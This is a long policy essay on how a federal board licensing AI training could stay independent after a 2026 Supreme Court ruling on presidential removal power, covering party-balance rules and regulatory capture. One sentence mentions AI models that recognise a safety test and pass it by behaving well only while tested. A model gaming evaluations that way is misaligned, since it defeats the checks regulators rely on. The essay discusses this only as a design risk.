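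In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any fault listed in the statute, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices held that he was entitled to do so and that the law protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause violated the separation of powers. The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court. Chief Justice Roberts classed all three as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

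The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* except as it applies to agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". Those agencies may still be independent, and Congress may set them up to help with its own work. The Court did not define where executive power stops, and it did not decide the status of the Federal Reserve or of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

James Madison wrote that the law could regulate the "tenure" of officers, and Roberts takes him to have meant a limited term during which the president may still remove the officer. Roberts cites Madison's 1789 plan for a Comptroller of the Treasury, who would have served for a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Congress may therefore still set five-year terms for an AI board and require the Senate's consent to a second one, but a fixed term will not stop the president from removing a member early.

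The majority did not rule on party limits. It also did not decide whether a judge can reinstate a wrongly dismissed official, an issue in the lower courts. Both *Myers* and *Humphrey's Executor* were suits for back pay. Even if Congress found a valid way to protect board members, a dismissed member might win only back pay while someone else voted on the licences.

### The arguments of the majority and the dissent

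The majority's main argument is about accountability. Voters elect one president, who has to carry out the laws through other people. If those people can use his power against his wishes, voters no longer know whom to blame. Roberts relies on Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", which is close to what critics of licensing boards argue today. He adds that the First Congress recognised the president's power of removal in 1789, when it created the first departments.

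He also doubts that independent agencies are independent of politics. He argues that an agency shielded from the president tends to depend more on Congress, and quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support. He sees no limit to Slaughter's position that Congress may protect officials whenever this is reasonable. By that standard, he writes, Congress could take control of the Department of Commerce or most of the Department of Justice away from the president.

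Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argues that Congress's power to design offices lets it limit the grounds for dismissing members of the FTC, since Congress created the agency and nothing in the Constitution's text forbids such limits. In her account, the debate of 1789 was about whether the Senate should share in removals and left open whether Congress could restrict the president's reasons. The same Congress put the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom no president could dismiss from those posts, on a five-member commission that managed the national debt. From 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways, presidents of both parties accepted for-cause protection at dozens of agencies.

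Sotomayor also thinks the majority gives too much weight to the power to remove members. A president usually names the chair, can influence an agency through its budget, and could always dismiss a member who neglected the job. She would let Congress and the president decide how to balance accountability with continuity and impartiality in each field. Nuclear energy is one of her examples of a field they chose to keep at some distance from party politics.

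The dissent is more convincing about 1789, since even some scholars who favour strong presidential power agree that the First Congress did not settle the question of for-cause limits on removal. The majority has a stronger case on the FTC, which plainly does executive work, as the Court had acknowledged in 1988.

For a board that licenses AI training, the argument from accountability works only when the public can see what the president does. A president who dismisses a member for refusing a licence has to answer for it. But if a member grants the licence because she fears dismissal, the published decision will cite only the safety case, and voters may never learn of the president's influence.

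Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worries in a separate opinion that presidents now control many regulators at once, so a company that displeases the White House might escape one agency only to face another. Control over training licences would add considerably to that power, because a leading developer that can survive an FTC fine may not survive a year of being barred from training new models while its rivals continue.

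### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court left Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was removing her over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office, which she denies. Her term runs to 2038, and the law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*, a district judge, Jia Cobb, found that Trump was probably wrong to dismiss Cook without notice or a hearing, and that conduct from before she took office was probably not a sufficient cause.

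The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook because she had not had sufficient notice and a chance to respond (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three Democratic appointees (Lucas, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*, 2026). The judge's order protecting Cook stays in force until her lawsuit ends (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook*, 2026).

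Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes it as holding that the governors' protection is constitutional. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) says the Court left room for the protection without definitively resolving the question.

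In *Slaughter*, Roberts suggests that the Federal Reserve may be exempt from the general rule to the extent that it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both banks influenced monetary policy, and neither was under the president's full control. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25.

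However, the Federal Reserve also writes rules for commercial banks and penalises those that break them, which looks much like the FTC's work. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that concurring and dissenting justices asked how much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors remain protected from removal without cause.

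### The dismissals of 2025

For-cause protection had largely stopped working before the Supreme Court struck it down. Trump dismissed Democrats from the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within days of returning to office in January 2025, and three more from the Consumer Product Safety Commission that May. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress had created such agencies expecting them to keep some independence from the White House. District judges ordered several dismissed members reinstated, but the Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. By June 2026, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

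Of the agencies where members were dismissed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) most resembles the example board. On 13 June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden. Hanson had four years left in his term and said the president had removed him without cause.

Hanson's dismissal also shows how removal overrides a staggered schedule. When Trump took office, the NRC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The two Republican terms were the first to end, in June 2025 and June 2026, so without a removal Trump could not have replaced a Democrat until June 2027, a wait of 29 months, as in the example board's worst case. By dismissing Hanson, he ended the Democratic majority in less than five months and left two members of each party. The commission still had a quorum and could keep licensing reactors, but its remaining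 members now knew that the president was willing to dismiss a commissioner.

### What the ruling means for a licensing board

A board that grants and refuses training licences would almost certainly exercise executive power. It would apply an act of Congress to private companies, attach binding conditions, order pauses and probably write rules. Under the majority's reasoning, any one of these might be enough to make its power executive. The National Law Review notes that Sotomayor's dissent includes the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. If Congress copied the NRC's removal clause into an AI law, a president could probably ignore it.

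If the Court struck down the removal clause, the board's licensing power would probably survive. Roberts notes in a footnote that when the Court has found a removal clause invalid, it has cut out the clause and left the rest of the statute in place. The president might then control a board that Congress had set up to regulate AI training independently. Gorsuch asks whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known this would happen, and he points out that the power is hard to take back. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of each chamber to recover it if the president vetoes the repeal.

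Congress can state in a new law what should happen if the courts strike down the members' protection from removal. If the whole licensing requirement then lapsed, every developer that wanted to train without a licence would have a reason to challenge the removal clause. A safer fallback would keep the requirement and add other checks, such as publishing more of the safety case or letting outside scientists challenge a licence in court.

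If a court struck down the removal restriction, the board's earlier decisions would not automatically become invalid. In *Collins*, the Court held that an invalid removal restriction does not by itself void the actions of a properly appointed official, and that a challenger must show that the restriction caused harm. A developer whose application the board had refused would need evidence that the president had wanted to replace the members and that the restriction had stopped him.

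### Possible routes to independence

Congress would have difficulty extending the Federal Reserve's exception from at-will removal to the board. The exception draws on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI regulator has no comparable history, however important its work. Placing the licensing board inside the Federal Reserve might not protect its members either, because the exception rests on monetary policy. Licensing AI training would give the Federal Reserve more executive power of the kind that already troubles some of the justices.

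Protecting members from removal has much firmer legal support if the board only gives advice. Roberts cites a 1976 ruling that treats gathering information and reporting on it as help to Congress. Congress could therefore protect the members of an advisory board like the one in the Sanders bill and leave licensing to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The secretary could reject the board's advice, but the law could make that harder by requiring the board to publish its opinion of each safety case before the secretary decides, and the secretary to answer it in writing. If the law also barred the secretary from issuing a licence without the board's consent, the board would share in the licensing decision and its members would probably lose their protection from removal.

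Congress could also create a tribunal to hear appeals from licensing decisions. The Court left open whether judges of bodies such as the Tax Court can have protected terms, and in 1958 it had protected the members of a commission that only decided war claims. The tribunal would have to be kept well separate from investigation and rule-making, because the Court treated the FTC's in-house cases as executive in *Slaughter*. It would also tend to hear only developers' appeals against refusals, since nobody in the case would have a reason to appeal against a licence that the regulator should have refused. The law would need to give someone else that right, perhaps the advisory board.

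Congress could also protect the scientists who assess safety cases from political dismissal, so that their written findings would be hard to suppress even if the board overruled them. Jones Day observes that *Slaughter* does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, although it may encourage challenges to their protection too. Protecting the scientists would be a limited safeguard, because the president's appointees would still make the final decision, and Gorsuch mentions a 2026 rule that removes ordinary civil-service protection from tens of thousands of policy-related posts.

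If the law required only notice and reasons, the president could dismiss any member but would have to explain why. Cook's case offers limited support for this rule, because her right to respond came from a law that allowed removal only for cause. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are a better comparison. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the watchdogs, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. After *Slaughter*, a president could argue that even a 30-day wait restricts his power. A duty to publish reasons after the dismissal would be easier to defend, and voters could still see whether the dismissal followed a licensing vote.

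The public presidential promise that Sunstein suggests as a fallback avoids the constitutional problem because it is not law. Custom has protected regulators before. Gorsuch notes that the statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no removal clause, and that these agencies had generally acted independently anyway. But a promise binds only the president who makes it. If the president who took office in January 2029 kept such a promise for four years, a member appointed in July 2032 would be covered by it for less than seven months before the next president took office. A president who had disregarded a for-cause statute would probably also be willing to break a promise.

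A state could create a board whose members are protected from early removal, since *Slaughter* concerns only the federal president. States have long divided executive power in ways the federal Constitution does not allow. Roberts recounts that most early governors could act only with the consent of a council. California, which nearly created a Board of Frontier Models in 2024, could give the members of a future board fixed terms and for-cause protection if its constitution permits. The main danger is that Congress could override the state's law. Developers could also move training runs to data centres elsewhere, and a state board would have less access to classified information about threats. The turnover that Hauge and colleagues found on utility commissions suggests that board members would also face pressure from state politics.

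The remaining option is to keep the board outside government. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The fund would pay for a supervisor inside each company who could stop certain actions, including the start of a training run above a set amount of computing power. The supervisor's authority would come from a contract. The paper's test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor", and a contract can set removal rules that a federal statute can't. For example, it could let only the other members of the independent body remove a member.

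If board members could remove each other by majority vote, three members of a five-member board could expel two critics. Requiring all four colleagues to agree would prevent this, but a single ally could then protect a member who had done something seriously wrong. A published list of grounds for removal and a hearing before outside arbitrators would reduce both risks.

The larger weakness is that a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their arrangement would need legislation to last, and legislation would probably bring back the president's power to remove members. In 2010, the Supreme Court considered an accounting oversight board that Congress had set up as a private non-profit corporation with the power to regulate auditors. The Court struck down the members' protection from removal because two layers of for-cause rules separated them from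 the president. If Congress made the AI body's approval compulsory and left removal entirely to its members, the president would have even less control over that body than he had over the accounting board.

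## Limits on members from one party

Unlike rules on removal, a party limit restricts whom a president may appoint. On the example board, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party. If the president's party holds three seats, he may fill the other two, the minority seats, only with people from outside it. They need not come from the other main party, so the board would still comply if he appointed two independents or two libertarians, or left both seats empty.

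In 1882, Congress first limited how many members of a commission could come from one party. The limit applied to a five-member commission that kept polygamists from voting in Utah. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel 2018) traces the idea from there to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the FTC and dozens of later bodies. More than half of federal agencies headed by several members now have a party limit. It is unclear why Congress adopted the first ones. In Woodrow Wilson's time, senators suggested that the limits would make agencies less partisan and more expert, but they did not explain how.

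The law on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) only sets a maximum number of members from one party. It does not divide the seats between the two main parties, although *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* (Brown and Candeub, 2010) describes it as giving the majority to the president's party and the remaining seats to the other major party. A new president often inherits a board on which the other party has the majority, and the limit gives him no right to change that before a term ends.

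Some laws reserve seats for particular parties. *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Brian D. Feinstein and Daniel J. Hemel*, a submission to the Supreme Court about Delaware's judges, gives the example of Ohio's county election boards, where two of the four members come from the party that won the most votes for governor and two from the party that came second. Other laws cap each party at half the seats on an even-numbered board, as at the Federal Election Commission.

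### How the law establishes a member's party

When the executive branch applies a party limit, it considers only a member's party registration on the day of an appointment. The Justice Department took this position in 2004 in a dispute over the US Commission on Civil Rights, an eight-member advisory body on which no party may have more than four members. Two Republican members had re-registered as independents. President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, so six of the eight members were current or recent Republicans.

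The same manoeuvre would work on the example board. If one of the president's three allies re-registered as an independent, the president could give the next open minority seat to a fourth ally. Congress could prevent this by treating anyone who had belonged to a party in the previous five years as still a member. It would also need a test for people from states that do not register voters by party, such as Texas and Virginia. Past donations and the party primaries they voted in would be the obvious evidence.

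Presidents have seldom used independents to avoid the party limit at regulatory agencies. Feinstein and Hemel looked at 216 appointments between 1979 and 2014 in which the president had to choose someone from outside his own party, and found only seven independents. Democratic presidents appointed three who had worked for Republican senators. Republican presidents appointed two whom Democratic presidents later chose for other posts. Only one of the seven appointments, Ronald Reagan's choice of Mary Azcuenaga for the FTC, drew a recorded complaint.

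Researchers have found no case of a president openly exceeding a party limit, or of a company asking a court to overturn a decision because the agency had too many members of one party. The courts have therefore had little chance to decide what party membership means. A developer that lost a licensing vote by 3–2 might well bring such a case, since delaying or overturning the refusal could be worth billions of dollars to it.

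### How presidents choose minority members

By custom, the Senate leader of the party opposing the president recommends candidates for the minority seats. Bob Dole sent Republican names to President Clinton, and Tom Daschle and Harry Reid sent Democratic names to President George W. Bush. The White House may accept a name or suggest another, and the two sides often bargain over unrelated business along with the nominations. Jon Kyl, a former Republican whip, told Feinstein and Hemel that the minority "is always looking for leverage, and nominations for anything work".

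The leaders can only recommend members, because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint officers who carry out federal law. For this reason, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let congressional leaders choose four members of the Federal Election Commission in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress therefore could not let the Senate minority leader fill two seats on an AI licensing board. Presidents have also sometimes ignored the leaders' recommendations. Dole complained that Clinton was appointing "Clinton Republicans", and Reid protested in 2008 that the Bush White House had stopped cooperating.

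Brown and Candeub report that from about 1997 the Senate usually confirmed FCC nominees in pairs or larger packages, so a president who wanted his own candidate had to accept one from the other party. This custom has offered less protection since November 2013, when the Senate began to let a simple majority end debate on such nominations, because a president whose party controls the Senate no longer needs the minority's votes.

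### Whether minority members hold different views

Supporters of party limits believe that minority-party members bring different views to the board, that these views affect how they vote, and that their votes or arguments expose or prevent bad decisions. If any of these claims is false, the limit accomplishes little.

For a long time, many observers doubted that members from different parties held different views. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that presidents of both parties had avoided appointing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party. James Quello, whom President Nixon appointed to the FCC as a Democrat, had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

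Feinstein and Hemel tested this on 578 people appointed by six presidents to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. The agencies include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the two models for Hastings-Woodhouse's AI board. They estimated each person's politics from a database of political donations that places donors near one another if they gave to similar candidates. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

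| President | Average score of appointees from his own party | Average score of appointees from the other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–14) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The gap under Obama was about two and a half times the gap under Carter. The Democrats Reagan appointed scored, on average, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. After 2000, by contrast, the Democrats appointed had nearly the same range of scores whether the president was a Republican or a Democrat, and the same was true of the Republicans appointed.

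Most other senior officials are not subject to a party limit, which makes them a useful comparison. Under Reagan, appointees to the 23 agencies had scores much like those of other senior appointees, so the limits seem to have had little effect. Under Obama, the agency appointees formed two groups, one liberal and one conservative, while his other appointees formed a single liberal group.

Feinstein and Hemel attribute the change mainly to the ideological sorting of the parties. When both parties contained liberals and conservatives, a president could find a qualified ally in the other party. Such candidates became scarce as conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party.

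The data are a poor fit for the main rival explanation, that senators force presidents to appoint real opponents. If that were true, the Republicans Obama appointed after November 2013, when their party lost the power to block his nominees, should have been more liberal than those he appointed before. Those appointed in the next 12 months were slightly more conservative. Across all six presidents, appointees from the other party were closer to the president's position when their party held more Senate seats, which is the opposite of what the Senate explanation predicts.

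Donations are an imperfect guide to beliefs. Someone who hopes for a minority-party seat might give to that party's candidates to look loyal, and a fifth of appointees had no usable donation record. But if ambitious people were disguising their views, their giving should have changed once they had the job, and the scores of FCC commissioners barely moved. A third of the commissioners had also given to candidates of both parties, which someone trying to look loyal to one party would be unlikely to do.

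Party limits like those in the United States are rare in Europe. The political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get posts at agencies with greater formal independence. Governments apparently take more care to appoint allies when they cannot give a regulator orders. This supports having a party limit, because legal independence alone may make a board's seats more attractive to the party in power.

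### Whether the difference affects votes

The best evidence on votes comes from the FCC, whose members disagree in public far more often than those of other commissions. Daniel Ho used its divided votes to place commissioners on a single scale, without deciding in advance which outcomes were liberal. According to Feinstein and Hemel's summary of his results, most minority-party members voted like real members of their party. The most conservative commissioner was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Republican presidents.

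Brown and Candeub included unanimous decisions as well as divided ones, and found that party mattered much less. They collected more than 8,000 final FCC orders from 1977 to 2003 and analysed 32,515 votes by members other than the chair. In ordinary cases where the chair voted to approve an order, a commissioner from the chair's party had a 95.8 per cent chance of approving it too, compared with 92.1 per cent for a commissioner from the other party, a gap of 3.7 percentage points.

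Differences between individuals were often larger. When the chair was from the other party, the Republican Andrew Barrett had a 96.8 per cent chance of joining the chair in approving an order, and another Republican, Harold Furchtgott-Roth, had an 82.7 per cent chance. Brown and Candeub emphasise a wider gap of 23.8 points between two Democrats, Ervin Duggan and Benjamin Hooks. But Hooks left in July 1977, so his figure is based on a few months at the start of the data.

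The chair's role helps reconcile the two studies. The chair decides which orders come to a vote, and can hold back any that would lose or change one beforehand to satisfy a reluctant colleague. A minority member may therefore have influenced many unanimous decisions or none, and the voting record would be the same. Ho's method excludes unanimous cases, so it shows how members divide when they disagree but not how often they disagree.

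Party mattered more in disputes over the regional Bell telephone companies, where large firms lobbied on both sides. The gap in these cases grew from 4.0 points before 1997 to 7.3 points afterwards. Brown and Candeub suspect that the new custom of confirming nominees in packages brought in stronger partisans. Congress had also just rewritten telecommunications law, and Furchtgott-Roth, a frequent dissenter, joined the commission in 1997, which could also explain the increase. The gap in Bell cases had also been larger when the FCC had seven members (11.2 points) than after it shrank to five (6.6 points). If size was the cause, giving an AI board seven seats to steady its policy might also produce more party-line votes. The comparison is weak, however, because the commission's cases and members changed over the same period.

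The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer parallel to an AI licensing board, and its members rarely disagreed on the record. In Ho's figures, nuclear commissioners averaged three dissents or separate concurrences each, compared with 172 for FCC commissioners. Party may matter less in technical licensing, or the staff may settle most disputes before the commissioners vote. The law could make disagreements on an AI board easier to see by setting a deadline for a vote on each safety case, so that the chair could not delay a contested application indefinitely.

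### Whether disagreement improves decisions

A minority-party member could improve the board's decisions by warning outsiders. Congress can't read every safety case, but a dissent can alert it to a possible problem, which is why political scientists compare dissents to fire alarms. The dissenter can also tell members of Congress what the majority overlooked and how they might reverse its decision. To do this, the minority needs full access to the evidence and its own technical staff. If most of a safety case is confidential, the law must also let dissenters describe their objections publicly, provided they don't reveal how to copy or misuse the model.

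Loyalty to the appointing president may weaken a minority member's warning. Lee Epstein and Eric Posner found that Supreme Court justices, who have life tenure, sided with the government more often while the president who had appointed them was still in office. A minority member of an AI board may feel similar loyalty, and would also need the president's goodwill to keep the job.

Minority members could also change their colleagues' minds. In experiments, people who discuss a question with others who agree with them tend to end up with more extreme opinions. French students who mildly liked President de Gaulle liked him more after talking about him, and mock jurors who thought a defendant guilty became surer of it. Sunstein, who proposed the AI commission, argued in 2000 that having members from both parties could keep an agency from becoming more extreme in this way. Mixed groups moderate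 opinions more when people face a question for the first time than when they have debated it for years. A board judging new kinds of safety evidence might therefore benefit more from mixed membership than one that rules on familiar disputes, at least until its members form fixed positions.

Federal appeals courts, which usually hear cases in panels of three judges, provide evidence from real decisions. Thomas Miles and Sunstein found that judges' votes followed party lines much less closely on panels with appointees of both parties than on panels with appointees of only one. Richard Revesz found a similar effect in environmental cases. Commissioners differ from these judges, however, because they work with the same few colleagues for years, and a chair with three reliable votes can ignore the other two members. A rule that labels members by party may even encourage them to behave as partisans,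 as Miles and Sunstein acknowledge.

These studies all measure whether decisions became less extreme or less predictable from party, not whether they became better. Members of an AI board might compromise between approving and refusing a dangerous training run by granting a licence with conditions that don't reduce the danger.

A later study, *The Market Value of Partisan Balance* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2025), comes closer to measuring the value of balance. Delaware's constitution limits each party to a bare majority of the judges on its courts, which hear many of the country's most important corporate cases. A federal court held the system unconstitutional in December 2017, and the Supreme Court restored it three years later. Feinstein and Hemel found that shares in Delaware companies did worse than expected on the day of the first ruling and better than expected on the day of the second.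 The effect was concentrated in small and mid-sized companies, and they detected none among the largest.

Investors therefore seem to value politically balanced courts, although the evidence comes from share prices on a few days. The implications for a regulator are less clear. A corporate court serves companies and their shareholders, so their approval is a fair sign that it works well. If AI developers' share prices rose when Congress created a balanced licensing board, investors might expect predictable rules or a lenient board.

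### The constitutional dispute

Opponents of party limits raise two constitutional objections. The first concerns the president's power to appoint. The Justice Department argued in 1989 that the Senate's consent is the only check the Constitution places on the choice of senior officers, so Congress may not rule out candidates because of their party. Supporters can reply that Congress has set qualifications for federal offices since the early republic. Even Chief Justice Taft, who gave presidents a broad removal power in *Myers*, accepted that Congress could require reasonable qualifications.

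Ronald Krotoszynski and two co-authors made a narrower argument in 2015. They accepted either party limits or protection from removal, but objected to combining them because a president would then have to work through "political enemies" whom he cannot dismiss. *Slaughter* largely resolves this objection for agencies with executive power, since the president can now remove those opponents at will. It does not resolve the Justice Department's argument, which concerns appointment and would apply even to members without protection from removal.

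Feinstein and Hemel had already questioned whether party limits obstruct presidents at all. Without a limit, a president could fill every seat with allies and leave those members in place for his successor. On the example board, a president who took office in January 2029 after two terms of the other party would face five opponents and wait 29 months to replace three of them. With the limit, he would face only three opponents, and 29 months would be the longest wait rather than the normal one.

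Neal Devins and David Lewis studied 12 agencies with party limits over the period 1921 to 2005. After the White House changed parties, the new president's party took 13 to 14 months on average to gain a majority, while the president took 26 months to appoint a majority of the members himself.

The second constitutional objection is that party limits violate the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to join a political party. The law professor Jamin Raskin, now a Democratic congressman, argued in 2000 that the rules for the Federal Election Commission discriminate against people outside the two main parties. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in the Delaware case. It objected particularly to the rule reserving judgeships for the other major party, but it also struck down the ordinary caps because it thought they could not stand without that rule. The Supreme Court threw out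 the decision in 2020 because the lawyer who sued had no standing, and it did not rule on the First Amendment question.

For an AI board, this makes a reserved seat riskier than a cap. Reserving seats would keep people who are independent in name only out of the minority seats, but it would also exclude qualified researchers who belong to no party. If Congress reserved seats anyway, the law should state that the ordinary cap stays in force if a court strikes down the reservation.

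Two earlier lawsuits against the Federal Election Commission's party limit also failed on standing, because the plaintiffs could not show that the president would have chosen different members without it. A president could provide that proof by nominating a fourth member of his own party. The Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether he may do so, but its broad view of presidential power would encourage him to try.

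### Minority seats after Trump v. Slaughter

A president has less need to challenge the limit now that he can dismiss the minority. Suppose his party holds three seats on the example board and he dismisses the other two members. The board still complies with the limit, because no party has more than three seats, and the three remaining members are enough for a quorum. They can approve every application without hearing an opposing argument from a colleague.

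Several commissions have been left with one Democrat or none. The dismissals of 2025 left no Democrats on the FTC or the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost its last Democrat without a dismissal in January 2026, when Caroline Crenshaw left after her term had expired. The FCC still had one Democrat, Anna Gomez, at the end of 2025.

The National Labor Relations Board's statute contains no party limit, but from the Eisenhower years presidents followed a custom of giving their own party no more than three of the five seats. Feinstein and Hemel found that the minority-party members appointed under this custom differed from the president about as much as those appointed under statutory limits. The custom depended on presidents' restraint, and it worked while they expected the other party to follow it in turn. A statute that sets only a maximum also depends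 on restraint, because it cannot make a president nominate anyone.

Congress could strengthen the limit by applying it to the members in office instead of all seats. One party could then have three members when five are in office, but only two when three are in office. The president could still dismiss both opponents and keep his three allies for a time, since the Justice Department checks party membership only when someone is appointed. But when one ally's term ended, the two remaining members would be too few for a quorum, and appointing a third ally would exceed the limit. The president would have to appoint someone from outside his party before the board could decide anything.

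This version would limit how long a one-party board could last, but it would not prevent one. If the terms of the two empty seats were the next to end, the three allies could run the board alone for two to three years. An independent who agreed with the president would also satisfy the rule. A president who disliked licensing might be content to leave the board without a quorum, depending on how the law treats applications the board cannot decide. Still, unlike the usual wording, this version would give a president who wants a working board a reason to fill the minority seats.

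### Whether party is the right dividing line for AI

Party limits became effective only when party became a good guide to a person's views. Party is still a poor guide to views on AI licensing. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both proposed licences, and the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require them, also has backers in both parties. President Trump opposes mandatory licensing, but moderate Democrats may also vote against the Sanders bill. The donation scores in Feinstein and Hemel's study measure general ideology, so two people at opposite ends of the scale could hold the same opinion about a training run.

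The example board could have three Democrats and two Republicans who disagree about taxes but accept the same kinds of evidence, tolerate the same risks and agree on every licence. This board would comply with the party limit. If its members were right about the evidence, their agreement would do no harm. But if they shared a mistake, such as trusting a test that models can recognise and pass by behaving well, nobody on the board would notice. Five Democrats who disagreed about that test would be more likely to catch the error, but the party limit would forbid their board.

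How much a party limit diversifies opinion on the board depends on how closely opinion follows party. Suppose every candidate is either cautious or permissive about dangerous training runs, and the president picks at random within each party. If half the candidates in each party are cautious, the chance that all five members share the same view is about 6 per cent, with or without a party limit. If 90 per cent of one party's candidates are cautious and only 10 per cent of the other's, that chance is 59 per cent for a board drawn entirely from one party and less than 1 per cent for a board split 3–2.

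A president who wants a permissive board will look for permissive people in both parties and, at present, will probably find them. An AI board created now would therefore resemble the commissions of the Carter and Reagan years, when a president could fill the minority seats with people who largely agreed with him.

If one party campaigns for licensing and the other against it, which could happen quickly, party will become a better guide to how members vote, as it did on many other subjects. The limit would then ensure some disagreement about risk, but it might also turn technical votes into party contests. Writing a limit into the law today would be a small constraint, and it would prevent the first party to take a firm position from filling every seat.

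A board controlled by one party could favour developers that support the president and delay their rivals. Party balance also protects against this, because a minority-party member would have a reason to expose it even if they agreed with the majority on every technical question.

### Other ways to balance the board

Congress could divide the seats by professional background instead of by party. Some laws already do this in small ways. At least two of the five members of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, must have worked in the private sector, and no more than one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board may have recently worked for a credit union. California's vetoed SB 1047 reserved seats for fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. An AI board built this way would be more likely to include someone who could find a flaw in a safety case. But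 people in the same field often disagree about acceptable risk, so a president could choose the most permissive candidate from each field.

Party affiliation is easier to verify than a view on AI risk, because the opposing party's leaders have the staff and the motive to check whether a nominee really belongs to their side. No comparable organisation represents people who are cautious or permissive about AI. If the law reserved two seats for members who were "concerned about catastrophic risk", almost any candidate could claim to qualify, and the president would decide whether to believe them.

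Outside bodies could do some of that checking. The National Academy of Sciences already keeps a list of candidates for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. For an AI board, Congress could ask several organisations with different outlooks to suggest names, such as a scientific academy, an association of security researchers and a consumer group. The president would probably have to be free to choose someone else, since a binding list would raise the same objection as a party limit. But if the president rejected every name from one organisation, the Senate and the public could ask why. The organisations would also need oversight, because developers fund much AI research and could gain influence over the lists.

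Splitting the power of appointment would be a stronger safeguard, since no single politician could choose the whole board. The president appoints only four of the eight members of the Commission on Civil Rights, and congressional leaders appoint the rest. This is possible because the commission advises and does not regulate. *Buckley* rules out appointments by congressional leaders to a federal board that grants licences, but Congress could split appointments to an advisory board that reviews safety cases before a secretary decides. States have more freedom. Under California's SB 1047, the governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, and each house of the legislature would have appointed two.

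For a federal licensing board, a party limit based on the members in office would work well with nominations from outside organisations. The limit would make it harder for one party to control the licences, and the nominations would help find members who disagree about the evidence. A president determined to have a compliant board could still dismiss the members who objected, but would have to do it in public and then persuade the Senate to confirm replacements from outside his own party.

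## Expertise, ties to developers and regulatory capture

A party limit does not restrict members' ties to the companies they regulate. The example board could consist of three Democrats and two Republicans who all used to work for the same developer and hope to return to it.

Capture is usually partial. Completely captured regulators are probably very rare, and closer study has cast doubt on some of the most famous cases, according to the conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book from the research organisation the Tobin Project. Much of the older evidence was simple correlation between what an industry wanted and what its regulator did, which can't show whether the regulator gave in or honestly agreed.

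The same doubt applies to any single approval of a training run. In the Texas Law Review (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow treats this difficulty as a reason to build protections into an agency from the start. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to her article, adds that reforming an agency after an industry has captured it takes good information and political will, and that Congress may be very slow to act.

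Companies can influence a board through members' hopes of a job with them, an outlook members share with the industry, control of information, and pressure from politicians. Rules about who may sit on the board can do a lot to limit the first two, but much less to limit the others.

### The hope of a later job

Barkow writes that agency heads often expect to join or rejoin the industry they regulate when they leave office, so they avoid making enemies there. This incentive could influence members of an AI board even if no company offered them anything, because they would already know which developers pay best for their skills.

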